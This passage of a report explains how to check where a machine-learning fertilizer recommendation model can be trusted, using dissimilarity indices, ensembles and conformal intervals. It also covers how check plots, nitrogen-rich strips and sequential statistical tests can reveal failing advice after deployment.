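3. Measure the distance from the new field to the most similar training field.
4. Divide this by the average distance between training fields. The result is the dissimilarity index, which is 0 for a field whose conditions match a training field exactly.
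5. Calculate the index for every training field too, using the nearest training field in a different cross-validation fold. A value near the top of this range becomes the threshold, and new fields above it are outside the area.

Suppose a model uses soil pH (standard deviation 0.5, importance 3) and rainfall (standard deviation 200 mm, importance 1). A new field has a pH of 5.0 and gets 1,000 mm of rain, and the most similar training field has a pH of 5.5 and gets 900 mm. The weighted differences are 3 for pH and 0.5 for rainfall, so the distance is √(3² + 0.5²) ≈ 3.04. If training fields are 4 apart on average, the index is 0.76. With a threshold of 0.5, the field is outside the conditions the model was trained on. Another field that has the same pH as its most similar training field but gets 300 mm more rain has an index of 0.38, so it is inside them.

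Meyer and Pebesma originally set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the training values. The default is now the highest training value, excluding outliers, according to *Estimation of local training data point densities* (Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues, 2025).

Meyer and Pebesma chose their threshold using simulations across Europe of 972 prediction tasks for which they knew the true values. In one case they studied in detail, a random forest trained on 50 locations had a cross-validation error of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The true error was 0.07 inside the area of applicability and 0.38 outside it.

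The area of applicability depends on how the developer validates the model. In another simulation, with clustered training locations, random cross-validation gave an error of 0.021, and leaving out whole clusters gave 0.039. Leaving out clusters also gave a considerably larger area. Each estimate was close to the true error within its own area (0.024 and 0.043, respectively). A low error from random cross-validation can therefore be accurate, but only close to the training data. Linnenbrink and colleagues likewise found in their Amazon simulation that cross-validation errors matched the true errors better inside the area of applicability.

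The distance to the nearest training field is a rough guide because it can be the same whether a new field resembles one unusual trial or fifty similar ones. Schumacher and colleagues instead count the training locations within the threshold distance. In their simulations, this count explained 71% to 74% of the variation in typical error, compared with 40% to 57% for the dissimilarity index. On a real map of plant diversity in South America, the western Amazon had a low dissimilarity index but few similar training sites.

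In both sets of simulations, the recorded conditions fully determined the outcome, so most errors came from gaps in the data. Fertilizer responses are far less predictable. The area of applicability shows only where a model should do about as well as it did in cross-validation. For the phosphorus response of African legumes, the model explained 4% of the variation in cross-validation.

### When several models agree

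An ensemble is a group of models that predict the same thing, and developers often treat disagreement among them as a warning. This can work well in familiar conditions. *Spatial Uncertainty Analytics for Budget-Limited Inspection of Hyperspectral Scenes* (2026) tested it on several aerial and satellite scenes, with training and test pixels drawn from the same scene. The tenth of pixels with the most disagreement had 2.6 to 7.9 times the scene's average error rate. Some of the models had seen some of the test pixels in training, which makes the ranking look better than it is.

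Models can agree about a new place because they have the same gap in their data. The trees in a random forest, for example, all predict averages of training outcomes. On soil more acid than any in the training data, they predict roughly what they do at the edge of that data, so they don't disagree more as acidity increases. In Meyer and Pebesma's simulated case, the spread among the trees didn't match the pattern of the errors, while the dissimilarity index correlated with the errors at 0.71.

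*Wrong Together* (2026) measured shared errors outside farming, in simulators of how people in different countries answer questions. The simulators shared 58% of their error variance. Their disagreement was a better guide to errors in contrasts (differences between two estimates) than to errors in absolute levels, perhaps because a shared error cancels when one estimate is subtracted from another. The response to fertilizer is also a difference between two estimates. But if all the farm models lack data on acidity, they can all overestimate the response itself, and that error doesn't cancel.

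### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to put an interval around a new prediction. Suppose developers keep 100 calibration fields out of training, and the model predicts yield to within 1,200 kg/ha on 90 of them. The 90% interval for a new field is then the prediction plus or minus about 1,200 kg/ha, with a small allowance for the limited number of calibration fields. If new fields come from the same population as the calibration fields, these intervals contain the measured yield at least 90% of the time on average, however poor the model is.

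The intervals can fail when the mix of fields changes. Suppose that errors stay within 1,200 kg/ha on 45% of acid fields and 95% of the others. If one field in ten is acid, the intervals cover 90% of all fields. In a district where nine in ten are acid, they cover

0.9 × 45% + 0.1 × 95% = 50%

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) corrects for this by weighting each calibration error by how much more or less common that field's conditions are at the new site. Here, each acid field gets a weight of 9, each other field gets one-ninth, and the interval widens until it covers nearly all the errors on acid fields. Developers can estimate the weights with a classifier like the one for trial sites, because the ratio (1 − p)/p gives the weight for each field.

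The correction makes the data less informative. The 10 acid fields now carry 90% of the weight, so by a rule of thumb in *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024), the 100 calibration fields are only as informative as about 12 equally weighted ones. *KMM-CP* (2026) points out that conditions at the new site must occur in the calibration data, so no weighting can help if none of the calibration fields is acid. The method also requires outcomes under given conditions to follow the same distribution in both places (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024), so it cannot correct for response shift.

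Tests across regions have had mixed results. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) used a weighted method to classify land use in satellite images from around the world. Its sets of possible labels contained the right one 88.6% of the time, close to the 90% target, but this rate, called coverage, was lower in Asia and Europe than elsewhere. *Uncertainty Guarantees on Automated Precision Weeding using Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports that a weed detector maintained its target coverage on new farms without retraining. This is encouraging, but it may not extend to fertilizer advice, because a photograph can show weeds but not how a crop will respond to fertilizer. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) recommends recalibrating with data from the new site if conditions there have changed, which requires local outcomes.

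For fertilizer advice, even valid intervals may be too wide to help a farmer choose a rate. With the plot noise of 697 kg/ha from earlier, even a perfect model would need a 90% interval of about ±1,600 kg/ha for the measured difference between two plots. That is more than the average response in the African cereal trials, so an interval around a typical prediction would include zero.

Different checks can also give warnings in different places. OSGeo's *Comparing uncertainty quantification methods for Random Forest-based digital soil mapping* applied several checks to one model of soil carbon in Estonia. In preliminary results, intervals were often wider and less reliable where the dissimilarity index was high, but not for every soil type. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024) likewise found that a model's uncertainty estimates generally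 got worse as new cases became less like the training data. An interval is therefore most trustworthy when a distance check shows that the field is similar to the training data.

### Missed problems and false alarms

Checks on a model's inputs can't detect response shift. If nobody measured acidity, Fields A and B have identical records. If A is in the training data, B's dissimilarity index is 0 and its interval is as narrow as A's, even though the model's advice for B is 50 kg/ha too high. Linnenbrink and colleagues note that maps have the same problem, since a new region can look familiar when important conditions are missing from the data, even though different relationships apply there.

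The area of applicability can also miss a condition that developers did record. If every training field is close to neutral, pH explains little of the variation in yield, so the model may give it almost no importance. The index then gives pH almost no weight, and a very acid field may be counted as inside the area. Meyer and Pebesma suggest that experts could set the weights instead, and an agronomist would give pH a high weight. Expert weights would also help because a condition that matters for yield may matter little for the response to fertilizer, and vice versa.

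False alarms are the opposite problem. Meyer and Pebesma note that a large distance means nobody has checked the model's error there, not that the error is necessarily large. The trial-site classifier is especially prone to false alarms because it uses any difference that separates trial sites from other land, whether or not that difference affects crops. If researchers chose sites near paved roads, a classifier with data on roads would mark remote villages as unfamiliar even if their soils were the same. Giving the classifier map coordinates or AlphaEarth's location-specific numbers could make almost every new district look unfamiliar.

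A model's inputs are often predictions too. Both African trial-site classifiers used soil maps produced by other models. Such maps tend to smooth out extremes, so a very acid field may appear only slightly acid. Where soil scientists took few samples, a map may show values close to the average, which makes the least-studied land look similar to the training data. Meyer and Pebesma suggest checking the area of applicability of the soil maps as well. For a single field, the farmer or an adviser can measure the soil's pH and rerun the check with that value.

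### What to do after a warning

A tool that detects unfamiliar conditions can give no advice, give the regional average rate or recommend a local test. Suppose a check flags 30% of fields as unfamiliar, and the model's typical error on the rest is 30 kg/ha. As before, the optimum rates have a standard deviation of 40 kg/ha, so applying the regional average rate loses $32 per hectare. The table shows the average loss over all fields.

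| Policy | Loss if the typical error on flagged fields is 60 kg/ha ($/ha) | Loss if it is 30 kg/ha, so the alarms are false ($/ha) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's rate on every field | 34.20 | 18.00 |
| Average rate on flagged fields, model's rate on the others | 22.20 | 22.20 |
| Average rate on every field | 32.00 | 32.00 |

Without the check, following the model's advice can be worse than applying the average rate. If the model's typical error on a flagged field is 60 kg/ha, switching to the average rate saves $40 per hectare, but if the alarm is false, switching costs $14 per hectare. Switching therefore saves money on average if more than about a quarter of the alarms are real.

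A tool could also move partway toward the average, giving the model's estimate less weight on less familiar fields. If the errors on flagged fields were independent noise, the best weight would be 0.31, and the loss on those fields would be about $22 per hectare instead of $32. But errors outside the training conditions often go in the same direction, for example if the model overestimates the response on all acid fields. Moving partway toward the average doesn't remove such a bias, so the plain average is safer until someone has measured outcomes on those fields.

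The average has to come from trials in the region. If a check flags a whole district because nobody has run trials there, an average from elsewhere may be just as unsuitable as the model's rate. The tool should then abstain, leaving the official recommendation in place, and notify the farmer that no tailored advice is available for the field. This also carries risk, because the official rate may be based on little evidence.

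Abstaining indefinitely would leave the least-studied districts with the oldest advice. Meyer and Pebesma propose using the dissimilarity index to decide where to collect more data. Developers can calculate in advance how much farmland each new trial site would bring inside the area of applicability, then start with the sites that would add the most. Two plots on one farm can't settle whether the advice works, so getting a local test means asking a trial network to include the district. The network should also test some fields that weren't flagged, because no input check can distinguish fields like A and B.

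## How can a failing recommendation be noticed after deployment?

If two fields have identical records but respond differently to fertilizer, no check on the inputs can catch the bad advice. The evidence has to come from the harvest, which happens once a season and depends heavily on the weather. If a tool's advice lowered wheat yields by 300 kg per hectare, or about 4.5 bushels an acre, the loss could easily go unnoticed among year-to-year changes in yield. *Applying Nitrogen-Rich Strips*, from Oklahoma State University Extension, describes an experiment at Lahoma, Oklahoma, where some wheat plots have received 100 lb of nitrogen per acre every year since 1971 and others none. In 1973, 1979, 1983 and 2001, both kinds of plot yielded the same, between 28 and 40 bushels an acre. In seven other years, nitrogen added at least 35 bushels, and the fertilized plots averaged 69.

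The researchers at Lahoma can see these differences because they keep unfertilized plots, but a farmer sees only the total yield. According to Oklahoma State University, farmers know that their yields change from year to year but not that the response to nitrogen changes too. If a farmer switches to the nitrogen rate a tool recommends and harvests 10 bushels less than the year before, the drop tells them almost nothing about whether the rate was right.

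### Experienced farmers can overlook what matters

Years of experience don't necessarily solve this problem. In *Learning Through Noticing*, Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014) studied Indonesian seaweed farmers, who tie pieces of seaweed, called pods, to lines and harvest them five or six weeks later. The farmers had grown seaweed for 18 years on average, with many harvests a year. Yet 86% of the 489 farmers surveyed could not state the size of their own pods, and 87% would not guess the best size, though nearly all could state the distance between their lines.

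The researchers then ran trials on 117 farmers' plots. Some trials compared the small, medium and large pods that a farmer already used, and others tested a wider range of sizes. Based on the trial yields and past prices, switching from the farmer's average size to the best one was predicted to raise income by a median of 7% in the first kind of trial and 38% in the second. The trials also compared two distances between pods. Farmers did pay attention to this distance, and most were already using the better one.

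Farmers watched or helped with the planting, weighing and harvesting, but this had no detectable effect on the pod sizes they used afterward. The researchers then gave each farmer a table of results from the farmer's own plot and discussed it with them. Two months later, the farmers were using pods about 7 g larger than they otherwise would have, on a base of roughly 100 g. That estimate is only borderline significant, and because every participant received a table, some of the change could be a delayed effect of the trial. Still, the change between the two follow-up surveys is hard to explain by chance.

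This suggests that a farmer using a fertilizer tool may learn little from a comparison plot unless someone weighs the harvests and shows them the difference. Farmers may also take such results more seriously than advice. About 40% of the seaweed farmers said they would change their methods because of results on other plots, while about 10% said they would do so because of a recommendation from a government or charity.

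A farmer who spreads exactly the rate a tool advises over the whole field produces no variation to learn from. In this respect, users of a tool are worse off than the seaweed farmers, who ignored pod size and so produced useful data by accident when they cut pods of many sizes.

### Plots that provide a comparison

A farmer can create the missing variation by treating a small part of the field differently.

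| Plot | Treatment | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| Check plot | The farmer's old practice | Whether the advice earns more than the old practice |
| Omission plot | The advised mixture without one nutrient | Whether that nutrient adds anything |
| Reduced-rate plot | The advised mixture with less nitrogen | Whether the nitrogen rate is too high |
| Nitrogen-rich strip | Extra nitrogen on top of the field's rate | Whether the crop is short of nitrogen |

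A check plot costs little if the advice is good. On Field A, a farmer who leaves 100 square meters at the old rate of 30 kg/ha instead of the optimum of 125 kg/ha loses about $1.80. An omission plot of the same size yields about 19 kg less grain if the crop would otherwise have produced 5 tonnes per hectare and omitting the nutrient reduces that by 38%, as omitting nitrogen did in Jamada's Kenyan trials. The larger expense is probably the labor of marking the plots and weighing their harvests separately.

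A check plot can mislead a farmer who looks only at yield. If Field B's owner moves from 30 kg/ha of nitrogen to the mistaken rate of 125 kg/ha, the harvest rises by 342 kg/ha, but profit falls by $9.50/ha because the extra nitrogen costs more than the extra grain is worth. Comparing profits at those two rates still wouldn't identify the better rate. A plot at 75 kg/ha would, because it yields the same 2,750 kg/ha as the rest of the field with $50/ha less nitrogen.

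All these comparisons except the nitrogen-rich strip have to wait for the harvest. Oklahoma State University Extension's *The Evolution of Reference Strips in Oklahoma* credits the idea of the strip to James Schepers at the University of Nebraska in 1990. Oklahoma State University later combined it with a handheld sensor that estimates plant growth from reflected light. The method works as follows:

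1. At or near planting, the farmer gives the field a modest amount of nitrogen, at most half the usual recommendation for the target yield.
2. The farmer drives over one strip two or three times, so that it gets plenty. For wheat grown for grain, the field needs at least 25 lb per acre from all sources and the strip at least 50 lb more. The strip should be at least 10 feet wide and 300 feet long.
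3. In mid-season, the farmer compares the strip with the crop beside it. If the strip stands out, the field needs more nitrogen.
4. To calculate how much, the farmer walks about 100 paces along each with the sensor. If the readings imply 50 bushels an acre in the strip and 30 in the field, the gap is 20 bushels. At 2 lb of nitrogen per bushel, the field needs 40 lb.

A strip of the minimum size needs only about 3.4 lb of extra nitrogen, though farmers who want a calculated rate also have to pay for a sensor. On 15 Oklahoma wheat fields, the method saved an average of 20 lb of nitrogen per acre. Johnson, Raun and colleagues (2003), in *Developing and Using Nitrogen-Rich Strips*, report an extra profit of $10 to $20 an acre compared with rates based on a target yield. But they helped develop the method, and target-yield formulas performed poorly in the Corn Belt trials. A crop sensor did no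 better than the regional average in those trials, so the sensor's calculated rate deserves less trust than the strip's simple warning of a nitrogen shortage.

A farmer can detect an excessive nitrogen recommendation with a ramp strip, where the nitrogen rate rises in steps from zero. The farmer walks along the strip to find the rate above which the crop gets no greener. A nitrogen-rich strip can't reveal an excess, because a field with the right amount and a field with far too much both look like the strip. Ramp strips have proved less reliable where the soil varies a lot within the field.

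### How soon check plots reveal a loss

Suppose 40 fields use the advice that loses 300 kg/ha, and each has one check plot. With the plot noise assumed for the local trials, the difference between two plots has a standard deviation of 986 kg/ha. After one season, the standard error of the average difference is 986 / √40 ≈ 156 kg/ha.

| Seasons | Standard error (kg/ha) | Loss divided by standard error | Chance that a single test at this point detects the loss |
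|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 156 | 1.9 | 49% |
| 2 | 110 | 2.7 | 78% |
| 3 | 90 | 3.3 | 92% |

If farmers use the tool on 10,000 hectares, each season of delay costs them $750,000 in grain at $0.25 per kilogram. With 200 check plots instead of 40, the loss would equal 4.3 standard errors after the first harvest.

The table assumes that the loss is the same every season. If weather makes the loss vary from year to year with a standard deviation of 150 kg/ha, the ratio is only 1.4 after one season and 2.0 after two. Adding more fields doesn't reduce the uncertainty caused by this variation.

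Without check plots, an agency might compare yields under the new advice with last year's. Suppose seasonal conditions raise or lower yields in all fields together, with a standard deviation of 500 kg/ha. The difference in yield between two seasons then has a standard deviation of at least 707 kg/ha (√2 × 500), however many fields the agency measures.

| Fields | Standard error with check plots (kg/ha) | Standard error comparing two years (kg/ha) | Loss divided by standard error, check plots | Loss divided by standard error, two years |
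|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 156 | 724 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| 400 | 49 | 709 | 6.1 | 0.4 |
| 4,000 | 16 | 707 | 19.2 | 0.4 |

Even ten seasons of data before the tool and ten after it would bring the ratio only to about 1.3. A check plot avoids the problem because it gets the same rain as the crop beside it. Neighboring districts that don't yet have the tool can also be used for comparison if they share the weather, though less precisely.

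### Testing after every harvest

An agency will want to check the results every year, but an ordinary significance test's stated false-alarm rate is correct only if the test is used once. If the advice does no harm and an analyst tests the accumulated results at the usual 5% level after each of ten seasons, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%.

Sequential tests keep the limit at 5% however often the analyst looks. Many recent ones treat the test as a series of bets against the claim that all is well. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, start with a wealth of 1 and multiply it after each outcome by

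1 + λ (z − ε)

Here z is the loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, ε is the highest average loss the user will tolerate, and λ is the size of the bet. If the true average loss never exceeds ε, wealth can't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

For check plots, z can be 1 when the advised crop yields less than the check plot and 0 when it yields more, with ε = 0.5. If λ is 0.4, each field where the advice does worse multiplies the wealth by 1.2, and each field where it does better multiplies it by 0.8. With a true loss of 300 kg/ha, the advice should do worse on about 25 of the 40 fields. Wealth after one season is then

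1.2²⁵ × 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 3.4

After a second such season it is about 11, and after a third about 38, so it passes the alarm threshold of 20 in the third season. An agency that accepts a 10% chance of a false alarm can use a threshold of 10 instead, which in this case brings the alarm one season earlier. Using the size of each difference as well as its direction would probably bring the alarm even sooner.

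The calculation treats the 40 fields as independent. But if the advice does badly in wet years and well in dry ones, a single wet year could trigger the alarm even though the advice is right on average. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (Lindon, 2026) provides a test that allows for correlated outcomes within a group. The test adds evidence only when a group is complete, and its most general version needs many groups. If each season counts as one group, the agency gets one new observation a year and still has a small sample after a decade.

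If 50 districts each run a sequential test with a 5% limit on false alarms, two or three could still raise one. Lindon notes that analysts can average this kind of evidence even when the results depend on each other. Averaging keeps the overall limit at 5%, but if only one district has a problem, its test's wealth must reach about 1,000 to raise the average to 20. At the rate in the example, this takes six seasons.

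### Late outcomes and conformal monitoring

Timans and colleagues assume that each outcome arrives before the next decision, whereas farmers make all of a season's fertilizer decisions before the first harvest. Such delays can prevent a failure from being detected. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated the gradual decline of a classifier for mental-health data. A detector that tracked the classifier's precision raised an alarm soon after the decline began if the true labels were available immediately. With realistic delays of months to years, it raised no alarm during the simulation. Tests on the three most influential inputs found no shift.

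Conformal monitoring is a family of sequential tests that rank each new observation against reference data. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so ranks that turn up too often are evidence of a change. The reference data should stay fixed because, as *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) points out, if new observations keep being added to it after a shift, later ones start to look normal.

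When labels are late, such a test can monitor the inputs instead. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) presents a version for shifts that come after a long stable period. After 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations, it detected shifts in artificial data and corrupted photographs two to five times faster than earlier methods. A network with 40 check plots would need a century to collect 4,000 yield comparisons, but a popular tool could receive 4,000 requests for advice in one season. The test could therefore reveal before harvest that the tool has spread to farms with different soils, but it could not reveal a response shift. The method in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) is designed to avoid alarms about harmless shifts, but it has the same limit.

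*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) monitors both the inputs and the model's errors. It adjusts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm when the errors still look unusual. If the errors change while the inputs don't, it attributes the alarm to a response shift. For a fertilizer tool, that diagnosis would require measured responses from paired plots.

Combining a few measured outcomes with many estimated ones can give a more precise estimate of the average loss than the measured outcomes alone. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, average the estimates and then correct that average using the cases that also have true labels. Suppose satellite estimates from 2,000 fields with check plots suggest an average loss of 100 kg/ha, but on the 40 fields where somebody weighed the harvests,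 the measured loss averages 200 kg/ha more than the satellite estimate. The corrected loss is 300 kg/ha. The correction works even if the satellite estimates are biased, but the estimates improve precision only if they track the real differences between plots. The method also needs some true labels in every round, so somebody still has to weigh harvests each season.

A staged rollout is also harder to evaluate when harvests arrive at different times. Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, designed a test for randomized comparisons in which the treatment can affect when outcomes arrive. The test compares the totals received so far, counting outcomes that have not yet arrived as zero. If the advised crop ripens a week early, the tool will look good halfway through the harvest for that reason alone.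 Lindon and Kallus therefore treat early results as describing what is known so far, and expect many users to wait until every unit has completed a period set in advance.

### Greenness, complaints, overrides and drop-out

Some signals arrive sooner than harvest weights or cost less to collect, but they are harder to interpret.

Satellite measurements of greenness can show a nitrogen shortage in mid-season. But an average for the whole field has the same weakness as a comparison between years, because rain also changes greenness. Comparing a strip with the rest of the same field is fairer, and Oklahoma State University Extension has published a satellite image showing a nitrogen-rich strip and a strip without phosphorus. The minimum strip width of 10 feet is only about a third of the width of a 10-meter pixel, so strips need to be wider for images at that resolution. Greenness is also a poor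 indicator of excess nitrogen, which can keep leaves green without adding grain.

**Complaints** depend on what farmers notice. Few farmers would complain about too much fertilizer, because it may not reduce the harvest, while a drought could bring many complaints about sound advice. Several complaints from farms with the same soil type in an ordinary year are better evidence that a recommendation is failing.

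The **override rate**, the share of farmers who depart from the advice, can be measured as soon as farmers buy their fertilizer. Suppose the rate is usually 30%, but in one district 90 of 200 farmers (45%) depart from the advice. That is more than four standard errors above the usual rate, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The farmers may know something about their soil, or the shop may have run out of potassium. A high override rate is a good reason to put check plots in the district, but not to withdraw the advice. The rate should come from sales records, because farmers' own reports of following the advice proved unreliable in Malawi.

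Farmers who lose money may stop using the tool, so drop-out can be a sign that a recommendation is failing. Drop-out also biases the records, because the harvests of farmers who quit are missing and the average gain among the remaining farmers looks too large, as it did in the Kenyan trials that Laajaj and colleagues studied. An agency should keep weighing the harvests of farmers who quit, or at least of a random sample of them.

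### Who keeps the records and decides to stop

Results from one farm's check plot are too noisy to judge a tool by, so somebody has to pool results from many farms. The developer has the advice records but also a reason to keep the tool running, and a fertilizer dealer has sales records but earns more when fertilizer rates are high. A public advisory service or research institute with no stake in the tool would be a better choice, if the developer shares the advised rates and farmers agree to share their harvest data.

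In Oklahoma, the number of comparison strips in farmers' fields rose from more than 300 in 2004 to 4,000 in 2008–2009, which shows that farmers will put them out in large numbers. But as farmers and dealers took over the work, the university lost track of how many acres the method covers. Farmers use the strips to make decisions about their own fields, so they don't need a shared record. No fertilizer service appears to have published a rule for using pooled check-plot results to decide when to withdraw its advice.

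Before the first season, a workable rule would specify how large a loss matters, how many check plots each district needs, who weighs their harvest, and what happens at each level of evidence. In the example with 40 fields, the agency could add check plots once the wealth passes 3 and return the district to its old rate at 10 or 20. A limit of 10 makes sense where the old rate is nearly as good as the tool's, because farmers then lose little from a false alarm. If the old rate is much worse, the agency should require stronger evidence.

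After withdrawing the advice, the agency should keep a small plot at the tool's rate in each of the 40 fields. Otherwise it would again have no comparison, and could not tell whether the alarm was false or whether a revised version of the tool does better.
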